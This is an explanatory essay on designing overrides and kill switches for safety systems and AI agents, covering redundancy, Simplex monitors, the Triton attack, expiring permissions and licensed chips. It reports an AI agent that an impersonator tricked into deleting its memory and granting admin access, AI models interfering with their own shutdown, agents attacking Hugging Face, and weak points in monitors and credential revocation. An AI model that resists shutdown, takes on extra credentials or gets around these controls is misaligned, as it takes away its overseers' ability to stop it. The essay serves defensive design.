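Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answers more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, that would have happened on about 127 tests, given how often each program failed. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

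Some programmers made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. About half of the faults turned up in more than one version, and these shared faults appeared in versions from both universities. The researchers thought people went wrong in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder, not because the specification was at fault.

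This doesn't make separate programs useless. The published counts allow a comparison between one version picked at random and a pair:

- A single version failed on about one test in 1,400.
- Both members of a pair failed on about one test in 77,000.
- If the versions had been independent, it would have been one in 2.7 million.

A wrong answer from both versions was about 54 times less likely than a wrong answer from one. That improvement is well worth having, but it is far smaller than the factor of about 1,900 expected if the versions failed independently.

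The experiment covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming might still be useful if engineers allowed for shared errors. Proponents of N-version programming attacked the work anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misrepresenting it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that no experiment could justify the assumption of independence for extremely reliable software.

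Cost used to limit the idea, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people are experimenting with many versions again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But models trained on much of the same text may well make the same mistakes, as the students did without sharing anything, and adding versions won't correct a wrong specification.

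### The Simplex architecture

Instead of writing the same complicated program twice, a designer can make the second one do much less. This is the idea behind the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has three parts:

1. A complex controller runs the system in normal use. It may be efficient and clever, but nobody has to prove that it is safe.
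2. A simple controller can keep the system safe but does little else. It is small enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.
3. A monitor watches the state of the system and decides which controller is in charge.

Before the system runs, engineers work out the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep it safe. The monitor lets the complex controller continue only while the system is certain to remain inside that set until the next check. Otherwise, the monitor switches control to the simple controller.

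Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second toward a stationary obstacle. Its simple controller only brakes, at 5 meters per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. The monitor checks every tenth of a second. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates as hard as the car can, say at 3 meters per second squared, until the next check. The car would then cover another 2 meters and reach 20.3 meters per second, and it would need 41.2 meters to stop. The monitor therefore has to hand control to the simple controller before the clear road ahead shrinks to about 43 meters.

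That calculation doesn't depend on why the car got so close. The complex controller may have a bug or a damaged chip, an intruder may have rewritten it, or it may be an AI system that has learned to favor speed. The monitor allows for the worst command the controller could give, so it doesn't have to identify the cause of a bad command. This is close to what an override needs when the cause of failure is unknown. The simple controller also keeps the system under control after the handover.

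The guarantee covers only what the engineers modeled. If ice reduces the braking to 2.5 meters per second squared, the car needs 80 meters to stop, and a handover at 43 meters is too late. The monitor also needs an accurate distance to the obstacle. And if all three parts run on one processor, a fault there can stop them together, as in Barr's account of the Toyota. The complex controller must be unable to interfere with the monitor, the simple controller or the switch between the controllers.

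The method also needs a boundary that someone can define and measure. Engineers can calculate a stopping distance, but it is much harder to specify every safe state of a company's computer network while an AI agent is working in it. Simplex is therefore most useful where an AI system controls physical equipment, or where a few measurable limits cover the worst outcomes.

### What an override may share without anyone noticing

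To find shared parts, a designer can trace everything the override needs back to its source, do the same for the system it stops, and mark where the two paths meet. They often meet in these places:

- Power: one panel or battery may supply both. This matters most for an override that needs power to act, like the shunt coils at Salem.
- Network: the order to stop may have to travel over the same network that the malfunctioning system has flooded with traffic.
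- Clock: permissions that expire are a good safeguard, but not if the system can set back the clock that decides when they expire.
- Sensors: two pressure transmitters on one small pipe will both go blind if the pipe clogs.
- Software: two different programs may still depend on the same operating system, the same library or the same automatic update.
- Login system: staff may need the company's ordinary login to reach the stop control. If that login fails, or an intruder takes it over, they can't get in.
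- Maintenance staff: someone who makes a mistake on one channel in the morning may repeat it on the other in the afternoon. Testing the first channel before anyone touches the second would catch many of these mistakes.

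## Protecting the override from attackers

Designers look for parts that a system and its override share, so that one accident can't disable both, but an intruder can also look for those parts in order to attack them.

### Failures that someone chooses

An intruder can choose when a part fails as well as which part. Goteti's average of λT/2 assumes that faults appear at random between tests, so a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average. Someone who disables a trip the day after its yearly test has almost a year to exploit the failure before the next test. If they can also read the test schedule, they may be able to restore the trip just before staff check it.

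Intruders can also cause several failures at once, and this does the most damage to the arithmetic. Take Goteti's vessel again, with each protection failing on one demand in 100, and suppose that once a century an intruder gets far enough into the plant's computers to open the control valve and disable every protection that depends on software. Leaving aside all other shared causes, the vessel would rupture about this often:

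| Protections besides the controller | Random faults only | With the intruder as well |
|---|---|---|
| One electronic trip and a relief valve | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 9,000 years |
| Two electronic trips | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 100 years |
| Three electronic trips | Once in 10 million years | Once in 100 years |

Adding a third electronic trip makes a plant's calculated risk a hundred times lower but doesn't protect it from an intruder. De Salis (2021) explains in *CYBER and IEC61511* that a technique that gets an attacker through one defense will also get them through the next one of the same kind. Voting among sensors has the same weakness. If all three transmitters share a password, an attacker can alter all of them with hardly more work than altering one.

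The once-a-century figure is invented. De Salis, who helps write the process industry's standards, says there isn't enough data for any precise figure, so engineers can only assess the risk of attack qualitatively. But the relief valve would still be worth far more than another electronic trip if the intruder came once in a thousand years. (The first row is a little generous to the relief valve, since an intruder might open several valves together and raise the pressure faster than the relief valve can lower it.)

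### The Triton attack

In 2017 intruders used malware called Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarizes an indictment of one of the accused, which alleges that the malware was designed to let the safety system run unsafely while appearing to work normally. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute.

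The intruders accidentally revealed themselves in August 2017, when several of the controllers detected an anomaly, went to their safe state and shut the plant down. The investigation that followed found the malware, and the FBI blames the anomaly on bugs in it. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* traces the shutdown to a check that compares the program between redundant units. A Schneider director said in Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* (2018), "The attackers messed up, which caused the system to fail."

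This is good evidence for one part of fail-safe design. The controllers didn't have to recognize malware, because a mismatch between redundant units causes a stop whether the reason is a damaged chip or an altered program. The redundancy also helped by giving the controllers something to compare, rather than by providing spares, which is the benefit the beta-factor model counts.

The August shutdown is poor evidence that a fail-safe controller can withstand an attack. If the malware had worked as intended, there would probably have been no mismatch, and the plant would have kept running with its override under the intruders' control. The plant also faced no emergency at the time, so nobody learned whether the compromised controllers would have responded to one. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports that Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist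 who investigated the shutdown, considered a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide the worst case. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told Fox Business that the logical next step would be to attack a plant's normal controls and its safety system together.

Entering the safe state also did not reveal what had happened. The malware had already caused a shutdown one Saturday evening in June, when one controller stopped. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports Gutmanis's criticism that the June investigation covered mechanics and engineering but not security. The plant restarted with the intruders still inside its network, and in August they affected six controllers.

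Schneider and Gutmanis disagree about what happened after the June shutdown. Gutmanis says that Schneider took logs from the controller and then dealt with what it thought was a mechanical problem. Schneider told Dark Reading that it was not on site, that the customer removed the processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory, and that cutting their power had erased the memory. Schneider tested them, found no fault and sent them back. If Schneider is right, a safety controller had shut down a plant and no one could find a reason, which alone should have made people consider causes other than wear and tear.

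### Defenses that software cannot alter

The FBI recommends putting safety controllers on their own network, in locked cabinets, and never connecting the computers that program them to any other network. The Saudi plant had a secure layout on paper, but Gutmanis found a badly configured boundary between its office and plant networks. Malware can also get into a network that has no outside connections. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a critical review of the two main safety standards, cites Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges after somebody apparently carried it in on a USB stick.

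Companies usually want data from their safety systems, so the FBI advises sending it through a one-way link. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes the usual kind, a glass fiber with a laser at one end and a light detector at the other. Nothing can come back along the fiber because the far end has no laser. This protects better than a firewall, which is software that an intruder may reconfigure. However, the link blocks a genuine order to stop as well as an intruder's commands.

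The Schneider controllers had a physical key switch on the front. Engineers could load a new program from their workstation only when the switch was set to "program". Schneider advises customers not to leave it in that position, but somebody at the Saudi plant had. The FBI now recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the key is set to "program". Plants still have to change their programs sometimes, though, and an intruder can wait until they do.

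A hard-wired trip does not depend on software. In Goteti's plant, engineers could put a push button in the wire that feeds current to the shutoff valve. Pressing it would close the valve even if an intruder had full control of the logic solver. A mechanical pressure switch in the same wire would close the valve without anyone having to act.

Relief valves and rupture discs, which are thin metal plates that burst at a set pressure, also work without electricity. De Salis lists them as safeguards that nobody can hack. An alarm is much more vulnerable, because it relies on an operator who may be looking at false readings. De Salis therefore recommends listing the safeguards against each major accident and checking that at least some of them are out of an attacker's reach. A relief valve also protects against dangerous pressure caused by a design error or a misbehaving AI system, but it can't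 correct a wrong chlorine dose or stop a computer program.

### What IEC 61511 has required since 2016

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 made security a binding part of designing an override. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* sets out the main clauses:

- The company must assess the security risks to its safety-instrumented system, covering intentional attacks as well as human error, their likelihood and consequences, and the measures taken against them.
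- The design must provide "the necessary resilience" against the risks that this assessment identifies.
- Anyone who wants to change the program, run a test or bypass part of the system must get past access controls.
- A bypass must leave the alarms and the manual shutdown working.

These rules are still current. The set of standards that IEC (2026) began selling in February contains the 2016 text with its 2017 amendment.

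The same review argues that the requirements would not eliminate any of the weaknesses that Chatham House, a British research institute, found at nuclear plants in 2015. These included unchanged factory passwords, undocumented internet connections, and operators who charged their phones from control-room computers. The review also criticizes the standard for requiring access control without indicating who should have access.

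The standard refers companies to three other documents for help. *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* reports that these total 479 pages and contain no concise guidance on how to comply. De Salis, who worked on the 2016 edition of the standard, accepts that it specifies no technique for assessing an attack.

The standard relies on an assessment rather than a list of specific measures, which would soon have gone out of date. A careful assessor would find an unchanged password and have to deal with it, but the standard sets no minimum for a careless assessor. Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* (2026) reports that companies commonly leave the assessment to their IT departments and don't treat it as part of safety. Its author runs a firm that sells security advice, so has an interest in saying this, but the claim fits what happened in Saudi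 Arabia in June 2017, when the people who examined a stopped safety controller were looking for mechanical faults.

Britain's HSE gives plants more detailed guidance on dealing with weaknesses in particular devices, although de Salis objects that a later version has "no special requirements" on diversity. The general standard, IEC 61508, may not go much further. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects a new edition in early 2027. A draft posted by BSI, the British standards body, apparently for that edition, sets binding requirements on malicious action only for hazard and risk analysis. For later stages, it calls protective measures "essential" but leaves the requirements to other standards.

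### The false stop as an attack

An attacker who can't disable an override may still be able to trigger it. The Triton attackers did this by accident, and each of the two resulting shutdowns lasted about a week. Under IEC 61508, designers should consider whether a needless activation would create a new hazard, but most security work concerns overrides that fail to act.

Setting off an override may take no skill. In 2018, passengers on the British rail operator Greater Anglia set off the emergency alarm without good reason 219 times. The delays came to about 4,100 minutes, or 19 minutes per alarm, according to Gazette (2019). Perez counts all 219 activations as malicious, but some may not have been, since the company's head of safety mentioned people who had fallen asleep and missed their stop.

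In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher deceived Ash, an AI agent that took instructions through the chat service Discord, by changing their display name to that of Ash's owner. When the researcher asked for privileged actions in the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account number hadn't changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and it accepted the name as proof of identity. It deleted its own memory files and gave the researcher administrative access. According to the test's summary, Ash also complied with an order to shut down, although a caption describes it only as beginning to prepare for shutdown.

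Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The test was small and informal, but an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. Giving the agent its owner's permanent account number would have prevented this impersonation, but not another attack in the same work, in which a planted document led Ash to try to talk other agents into shutting down.

False stops can also weaken an override. If an alarm has stopped a plant five times in a month for no reason, staff will be tempted to bypass it, and an attacker may cause false stops so that they do.

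### Checking who is asking

Requiring people to prove that they have the right to stop a system can prevent misuse, but it can also shut out people who need to stop it in an emergency. If only staff with a key could set off a train's alarm, most of the 219 false alarms would not have happened, but a passenger in a carriage filling with smoke would be unable to use it. Of the 89 alarms on Greater Anglia trains between April and early September 2021, 13% came from passengers who wanted help, according to the East Anglian Daily Times.

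A rough calculation shows how reliable the check has to be. Suppose attackers cause m false stops a year, each costing C. Genuine emergencies happen g times a year, and failing to stop in one costs L. If the check blocks every attacker but also locks out a fraction b of the people with a genuine reason to stop the system, it is worth having when

m × C > g × b × L.

If a plant suffers two malicious stops a year at $200,000 each, they cost it $400,000 a year. If it also has a real emergency once in ten years with $45 million at stake, locking everyone out of the override in emergencies would cost an average of $4.5 million a year. A password check therefore pays for itself only if it locks people out in fewer than about 9% of emergencies. That would be hard to achieve, since Goteti expects people under stress to fail at least half the time.

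A check can wrongly accept an attacker or wrongly reject the owner, and *Agents of Chaos* also describes one that could have done both. A researcher emailed two other agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents refused to believe it, and one rightly replied that accepting proof supplied by the sender would let the sender decide what counted as proof. They then confirmed their decision by asking the owner's Discord account, which the impostor had supposedly stolen. The warning was false, so they reached the right result, but if it had been true, they would have trusted the thief and ignored their owner.

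The same conflict is harder to resolve in implanted heart devices. A defibrillator in the chest monitors the heartbeat and gives a shock when the rhythm becomes deadly, and clinics can change its settings by radio. An attacker could turn off the shocks if the device accepted radio commands from anyone, but if it required a password, a doctor treating an unconscious patient far from home might not be able to adjust it.

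In an emergency, holding a strong magnet against the chest suspends the shocks from most implanted defibrillators without a password. Emergency staff do this when a device keeps shocking a patient who doesn't need it, for example because a broken lead is producing false signals. They don't need to know the cause or prove who they are, but they must be within reach of the patient. A remote attacker therefore can't use the magnet, and an attacker close enough to use it would have easier ways to hurt the patient. A red stop button inside a fenced plant is also protected by limiting who can reach it.

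### Easy to stop, hard to restart

The usual compromise lets people stop the system without a password but makes them prove who they are before they can restart it, change a trip limit or bypass a sensor. It also records every use. IEC 61511 follows this pattern by requiring access controls on bypasses and forbidding any bypass from disabling the manual shutdown. An intruder who gains access to the stop control can cause a delay, but can't put a dangerous system back into operation.

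The record is meant to discourage misuse and help investigators afterward. A fine of up to £1,000 may deter a bored passenger who is on camera, but it won't deter a foreign intelligence service or anyone using a stolen account.

Making the restart hard also gives an attacker more to gain from each false stop. If inspections keep a plant closed for a week, as happened in Saudi Arabia, someone who can trigger a stop once a month can keep it closed for almost a quarter of the year. The operators then need to block the attacker's route, because speeding up the inspections would mean restarting without knowing whether the controllers are sound.

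The compromise fails where a false stop is dangerous. If an abrupt shutdown in the plant example does an average of $5 million in damage, two malicious stops a year cost $10 million, more than twice what the plant would lose with no such stop. Adding a password could not make matters worse, however inconvenient it was, but it is better to remove the remote stop and keep a button that people can reach only on site.

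An implanted defibrillator can't be hard to restart either, because the patient may need a shock at any moment. In most models, the magnet suspends shocks only while someone holds it over the device. Emergency staff keep an external defibrillator ready in the meantime.

Railways have changed the passenger alarm so that, on current British carriages, it applies the brakes only if someone pulls it at a platform, Perez explains. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. A malicious passenger therefore can't use it to strand a train in a tunnel. The drawback is that frightened passengers may think nobody has heard them. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen people, some of them children, climbed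 out onto the track. At Clapham Common ten years later, around 100 did the same. The alarm worked as designed both times, but nobody told the passengers that it had been received.

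## Stopping an AI system by withdrawing power, access or permission

On the Metropolitan Railway in 1898, a guard whose train had stopped on the line had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, clipping detonators, which were small explosive charges, to the rail. When the next train's wheels set them off, its driver had to stop and then go forward only with caution. The company's Rule 86 made the absence of any further signal "equal to the exhibition of a Danger Signal", as Perez recounts. The driver didn't need to know whether the guard was hurt, lost in the fog or just slow.

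An AI system can run under a similar rule, working only while someone keeps giving it permission. But a driver could have ignored the silence and carried on, and an AI system might do the same. The permission therefore has to control something the system needs in order to run.

### The model and the program that acts on its output

An AI model turns an input into an output, usually text. Other software must act on that output to pay a bill or delete a file. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international agenda for AI safety research, accordingly distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components.

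Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. One payment goes like this:

1. The model produces a request to pay $8,000 into a certain account.
2. A program on the company's computers reads the request and turns it into a payment order.
3. The program sends the order to the bank with a credential, a digital key showing that the company lets this program make payments.
4. The bank checks the credential and moves the money.
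5. The program passes the bank's reply back to the model, which produces its next request.

If the bank cancels the credential, the process ends at step 4. The model can keep producing requests, but the bank will reject them all, however ingenious they are. Perez concludes more generally that because the program is conventional software, conventional measures will stop it whatever the model produces. It doesn't matter whether a bug or an intruder's planted instructions caused the request.

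This holds only while the model's output can't change the controls. An agent with administrator rights could create a second credential before anyone cancels the first. If the stop is a script on a computer where the agent can edit files, whether it works depends on the model's output. The best place for the check is therefore the receiving end, in this case the bank, which neither the agent nor an intruder in the company's computers controls.

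### Six places to cut

In their November 2026 analysis for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Feldgoise and colleagues divide AI systems into "intervention levels", from the hardware up to the software and communications that let a system act. At each level, at least one owner has the technical control to stop the system, and that owner may not be its developer. A stop can be narrow or broad at any level. At the network level, for example, it can mean blocking a single address or cutting the connections between many.

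For the payment agent, the options look roughly like this:

| Level and action | Who controls it | How quickly it works | What else it stops | Cause classes it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent session: end this run of the agent | The company using the agent | Seconds | Other tasks in the same session | Hardware faults and most design errors. Unreliable if an intruder or the agent can alter the program. |
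| Credentials and tools: cancel the payment key | Whoever checks the key, here the bank | Seconds to minutes | Everything else that uses the same key | All four, if neither the agent nor an intruder can obtain another key |
| Model service: block the account or withdraw the model | The company hosting the model | Minutes for an account, perhaps hours for a model | Other users' work, if the whole model goes | All four, unless the agent can switch to another model |
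| Network: block an address or cut a link | The company, its data center or its internet provider | Seconds to minutes | All traffic on the link, perhaps including alarms | All four, for harm done across the link only |
| Chip: let its license run out | A regulator or manufacturer, in current proposals | Minutes to days | Every job on the chip | All four, if the license check is sound |
| Data center: cut the power | The data center's operator | Seconds | Every customer's work there | All four, for whatever runs in that building |

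Stops near the bottom of the table depend less on software that an intruder or the agent might have altered, but they also stop more unrelated work. Data centers have batteries and generators that keep them running through a power cut, so a switch that cuts the power has to sit between the backup supply and the computers.

The times are rough estimates and start when the owner acts. Finding and persuading the owner can take much longer. ControlAI, which campaigns for such switches, warns in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system could need hours, days or more to get it stopped. That is believable, since OpenAI did not trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face made it public.

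Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where an incident comes from, what the least disruptive stop is, who controls it, how to reach them and how to check that it worked. Suppose the payment agent starts sending money to unrecognized accounts. The company may not be able to tell where the incident comes from, but it can answer the other questions. The bank can cancel the key with little disruption, the company should already have the bank's emergency number, and the bank's records will show whether payments have stopped. The company can then end the session and investigate. If money still leaves the account, something else has access to it, and a broader stop makes sense.

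Companies can already buy tools for the upper levels. *Agent Kill Switch*, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. MuleSoft claims a stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for services that check the blocked credentials, but not if the agent uses a password it found elsewhere. Buyers also have little to compare such products against, because there is no overarching design standard, as TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* points out.

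Computing companies also routinely suspend customers' accounts. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this method as usable now, but notes that a customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country and that suspension doesn't affect computers the customer owns.

### A command to stop and a permission that expires

All the stops described so far work only if someone sends an order and the order reaches the system. If an intruder has cut the connection, or nobody knows that a second copy of the agent exists, the system keeps running.

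An AI system can be given a permission that expires, so that it must keep requesting a new one and stops when none arrives. De-energize-to-trip circuits work the same way, with an electric current in place of the permission. A system that loses contact therefore stops, and so do any forgotten copies. The drawbacks are that the system keeps running until its last permission expires, and that a failure of the permission service can stop it unnecessarily.

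Suppose the payment agent's permission is valid for 60 minutes and its program renews the permission every 10 minutes. At 12:00 the program receives a permission that lasts until 13:00. At 12:01 the staff decide to stop the agent by refusing further renewals. The request at 12:10 fails, but the agent can keep working until 13:00. In the worst case, the staff decide just after a renewal and the agent runs for another 60 minutes.

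Now suppose that nothing is wrong with the agent but the permission service breaks down. The worst moment for this is just before a renewal is due, when the current permission has 50 minutes left. If the program keeps retrying, an outage of less than 50 minutes causes no false stop. (If it tries only once every 10 minutes, it may miss the moment when the service comes back, and the safe figure drops to 40.)

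With a 30-minute permission, the agent can run for at most 30 minutes after the decision to stop it, but a 20-minute outage can stop it needlessly. In general, a permission valid for V minutes and renewed every R minutes lets the system run for up to V minutes after that decision and tolerates outages shorter than V − R minutes.

| Valid for | Renewed every | Longest run after a decision to stop | Shortest outage that can cause a false stop |
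|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 29 minutes |

More frequent renewal restores some of the tolerance for outages without letting a bad agent run any longer, but that tolerance can't exceed V, which also limits how long the agent can run. If the agent is sending $10,000 a minute to the wrong accounts, an hour's delay costs $600,000 and half an hour costs $300,000. A company that can't afford either loss, but whose permission service sometimes fails for 20 minutes, also needs a stop command. The command stops the agent immediately if it gets through, and the expiry stops the agent later if it doesn't.

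If an agent can use its 60-minute permission to create an access key that is valid for a year, refusing to renew the permission achieves very little. Any key that the agent creates or passes on should expire no later than the agent's own permission.

The other is automatic renewal. If the service grants every renewal request, an expiring permission protects against lost contact but not against an agent that does harm while everything seems normal. Having a person approve each renewal wouldn't help much, since an agent renewing every 10 minutes would need 144 approvals a day, and most people would soon approve them without looking. Software could refuse renewal when it detects suspicious behavior, but then the stop works only if the detection does. Anthropic tested such monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, and Axios reports that it missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight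 every time. A simple limit, such as refusing renewal once payments to new accounts pass $50,000 in a day, would catch some of the harm that the monitoring misses, whatever the cause.

### Chips that need a license

A stop command can't reach a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes that AI chips should run only while they have recent authorization, regardless of who owns the building they are in.

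*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had proposed a simpler version. Each data-center chip would need an "operating license", a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. A security module on the chip would check the license and the chip's built-in software, and block the chip if either was out of date. The immediate purpose was to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working once its license ran out.

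A single module gives an attacker a single target, so Petrie would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls some simple operation that the chip can't work without, such as addition or the routing of data. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the operation it controls is off.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever issues licenses.
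3. The issuer, if willing, signs a license for that number with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Because the license fits only that random number, nobody can use it again.
5. Every operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another license.

The allowance counts operations instead of minutes, so an attacker gains nothing by setting back a clock. An idle chip would also keep its allowance for as long as it had power. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

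To use the chip without a license, someone has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Having so many blocks makes a failure to stop less likely but a false stop more likely, because one broken block makes the chip's results faulty. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of jamming in a year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail that way. The blocks are also subject to common-cause failure. One mistake in a shared design could affect them all, and anyone who stole the signing key could license every chip that relies on it. Petrie recommends mixing several designs, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign.

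The license period involves the same tradeoff as the payment agent's permission. Mark Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher, suggested to Hall that every data-center chip should need a message each minute to keep operating. Withholding the messages would stop a dangerous system almost at once, but losing contact for a couple of minutes would also stop every chip that depended on the service. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or, if necessary, carry licenses to the site on a storage device. That is reasonable for smuggled chips, which may run for years, but much too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which was over in two days.

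An expired license can slow a chip down instead of switching it off. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organization RAND in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. A month of training would then take more than eight years, but a one-minute job would still finish in under two hours. That job might be enough for an agent to send one harmful command, so the reduced mode works better as a limit on training than as an emergency stop.

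### What exists and what is still a proposal

Some parts of a chip-level stop already exist. CNAS notes that Apple uses on-chip security to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, that Google uses it to check remotely whether its data-center chips are intact, and that some companies sell hardware with operating licenses. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the startup Mithril Security demonstrated how the security module of an Intel processor can restrict the use of an AI model, according to Wired (2024).

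These features mostly protect against remote attackers or dishonest users, not against a well-funded group with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to harden them. Ansari adds four years for the new chips to become widespread. Even if the companies had started in January 2024, the chips would not be widespread until sometime between mid-2029 and early 2032.

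In April 2026 Ansari still classed off-switches built into chips as needing research and development. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technical obstacle to data-center controls but rate the readiness of on-chip controls as low. Updating the built-in software of existing chips to check for a license would be quicker than waiting for a new generation of chips, but the check would be easier to defeat than a purpose-built circuit. CNAS suggests this check as an extra precaution for exports to places where smuggling is likely.

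In 2026, the practical ways for an operator to stop an agent are therefore to end its session, revoke its credentials, or cut off the model service, the network or the data center's power.

### Copies running somewhere else

Every stop in the table acts on a particular account, link, chip or building. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since it can mean unplugging a cable, but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. Barnett and colleagues agree that shutting down an AI system is fairly straightforward while it stays in data centers, but they doubt it is feasible if copies have spread to personal computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines). The last resorts they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid, which would itself do enormous harm.

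When a model is released for anyone to download, its developer cannot withdraw the copies that other people already have. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how far AI would have to spread before an off switch became infeasible. Licensed chips would help stop copies running on new data-center hardware, even in a secret location, but not copies on older chips or home computers.

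This is a serious objection to any plan for stopping AI everywhere. It matters much less for protecting a particular bank account or water system, because a copy running elsewhere still needs a valid credential to get in, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

### When everything depends on one permission service

If AI systems need permissions that expire, a long outage at the service that issues them will stop every system that relies on it. Hospitals, banks and utilities that all used one service would lose their AI systems at the same time. Petrie warns that licensed chips would become permanently useless if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places.

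A second service would help with outages, as long as either one could renew a permission and they didn't share a power supply, a network or a software update. But the system would then stop only if both refused. As with two pressure sensors that must agree, this makes the system less likely to stop falsely but more likely to fail to stop when it should.

An off switch is also an attractive target. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that a hacker or a misaligned AI system might use one to shut down other AI systems. If those systems were defending a network, shutting them down would weaken its defenses.

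### The power of whoever issues the permission

Whoever can refuse a license for every advanced chip can pressure any country or company that depends on them. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement and expects many states to reject a switch that another government controls. The technical design can't remove this objection, because its purpose is to allow a chip to be stopped without its owner's consent.

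Dividing the authority reduces the danger, but the voting rule matters. If five governments must all sign every license, any one of them can shut down the world's chips by doing nothing. If three signatures are enough, stopping the chips takes three refusals, but any three governments can also keep a dangerous system running over the objections of the other two. Ansari notes that people have proposed shared control only in outline. One hard detail is how to treat a government that doesn't answer. Under an expiring license, silence counts as a refusal, so a government whose office lost its connection would be counted as voting for a shutdown.

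The stakes are smaller for credentials, because a company that can cancel an agent's access to its own systems gains no power over anyone else's. This is a good reason to rely on credentials where they are sufficient.

### Effects already in motion

Withdrawing permission prevents new actions but doesn't undo old ones. When the bank cancels the payment agent's key, it rejects new orders but may already have accepted 40 others for payment overnight. The company has to ask the bank separately to hold those. A delay between accepting an order and carrying it out gives people time to find the problem and cancel the order.

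Some effects happen too fast for an override to prevent, or continue after the agent is stopped. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations, and reversing the trades is slow and expensive. In another, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent does not restart the plants, and their output takes days to recover. The country needs stored water or another supply for those days, however good the override is. Barnett and colleagues also want power grids, stock markets and supply chains to have their own fail-safes, which could contain a cascade of failures while people look for the agent that started it.

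## Overrides that rely on the AI system's cooperation

A bank can cancel an AI agent's payment key without the agent's consent, but somebody has to notice the problem and cancel the key in time, and a capable agent might find another key first. Researchers have therefore also looked for ways to build AI systems that accept being stopped. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes the usual statement of the task, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The system should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and otherwise do its job well.

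A capable AI system will usually get more done if it keeps running, which gives it a reason to avoid being shut down. In tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown. Researchers disagree about whether the models were trying to preserve themselves or only dealing with conflicting instructions.

### The off-switch game

One idea is to leave the system unsure of what people want, so that it can learn from a person who tries to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose only goal is to benefit a human, but which doesn't know how much she would value a certain action. The robot can take the action immediately and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

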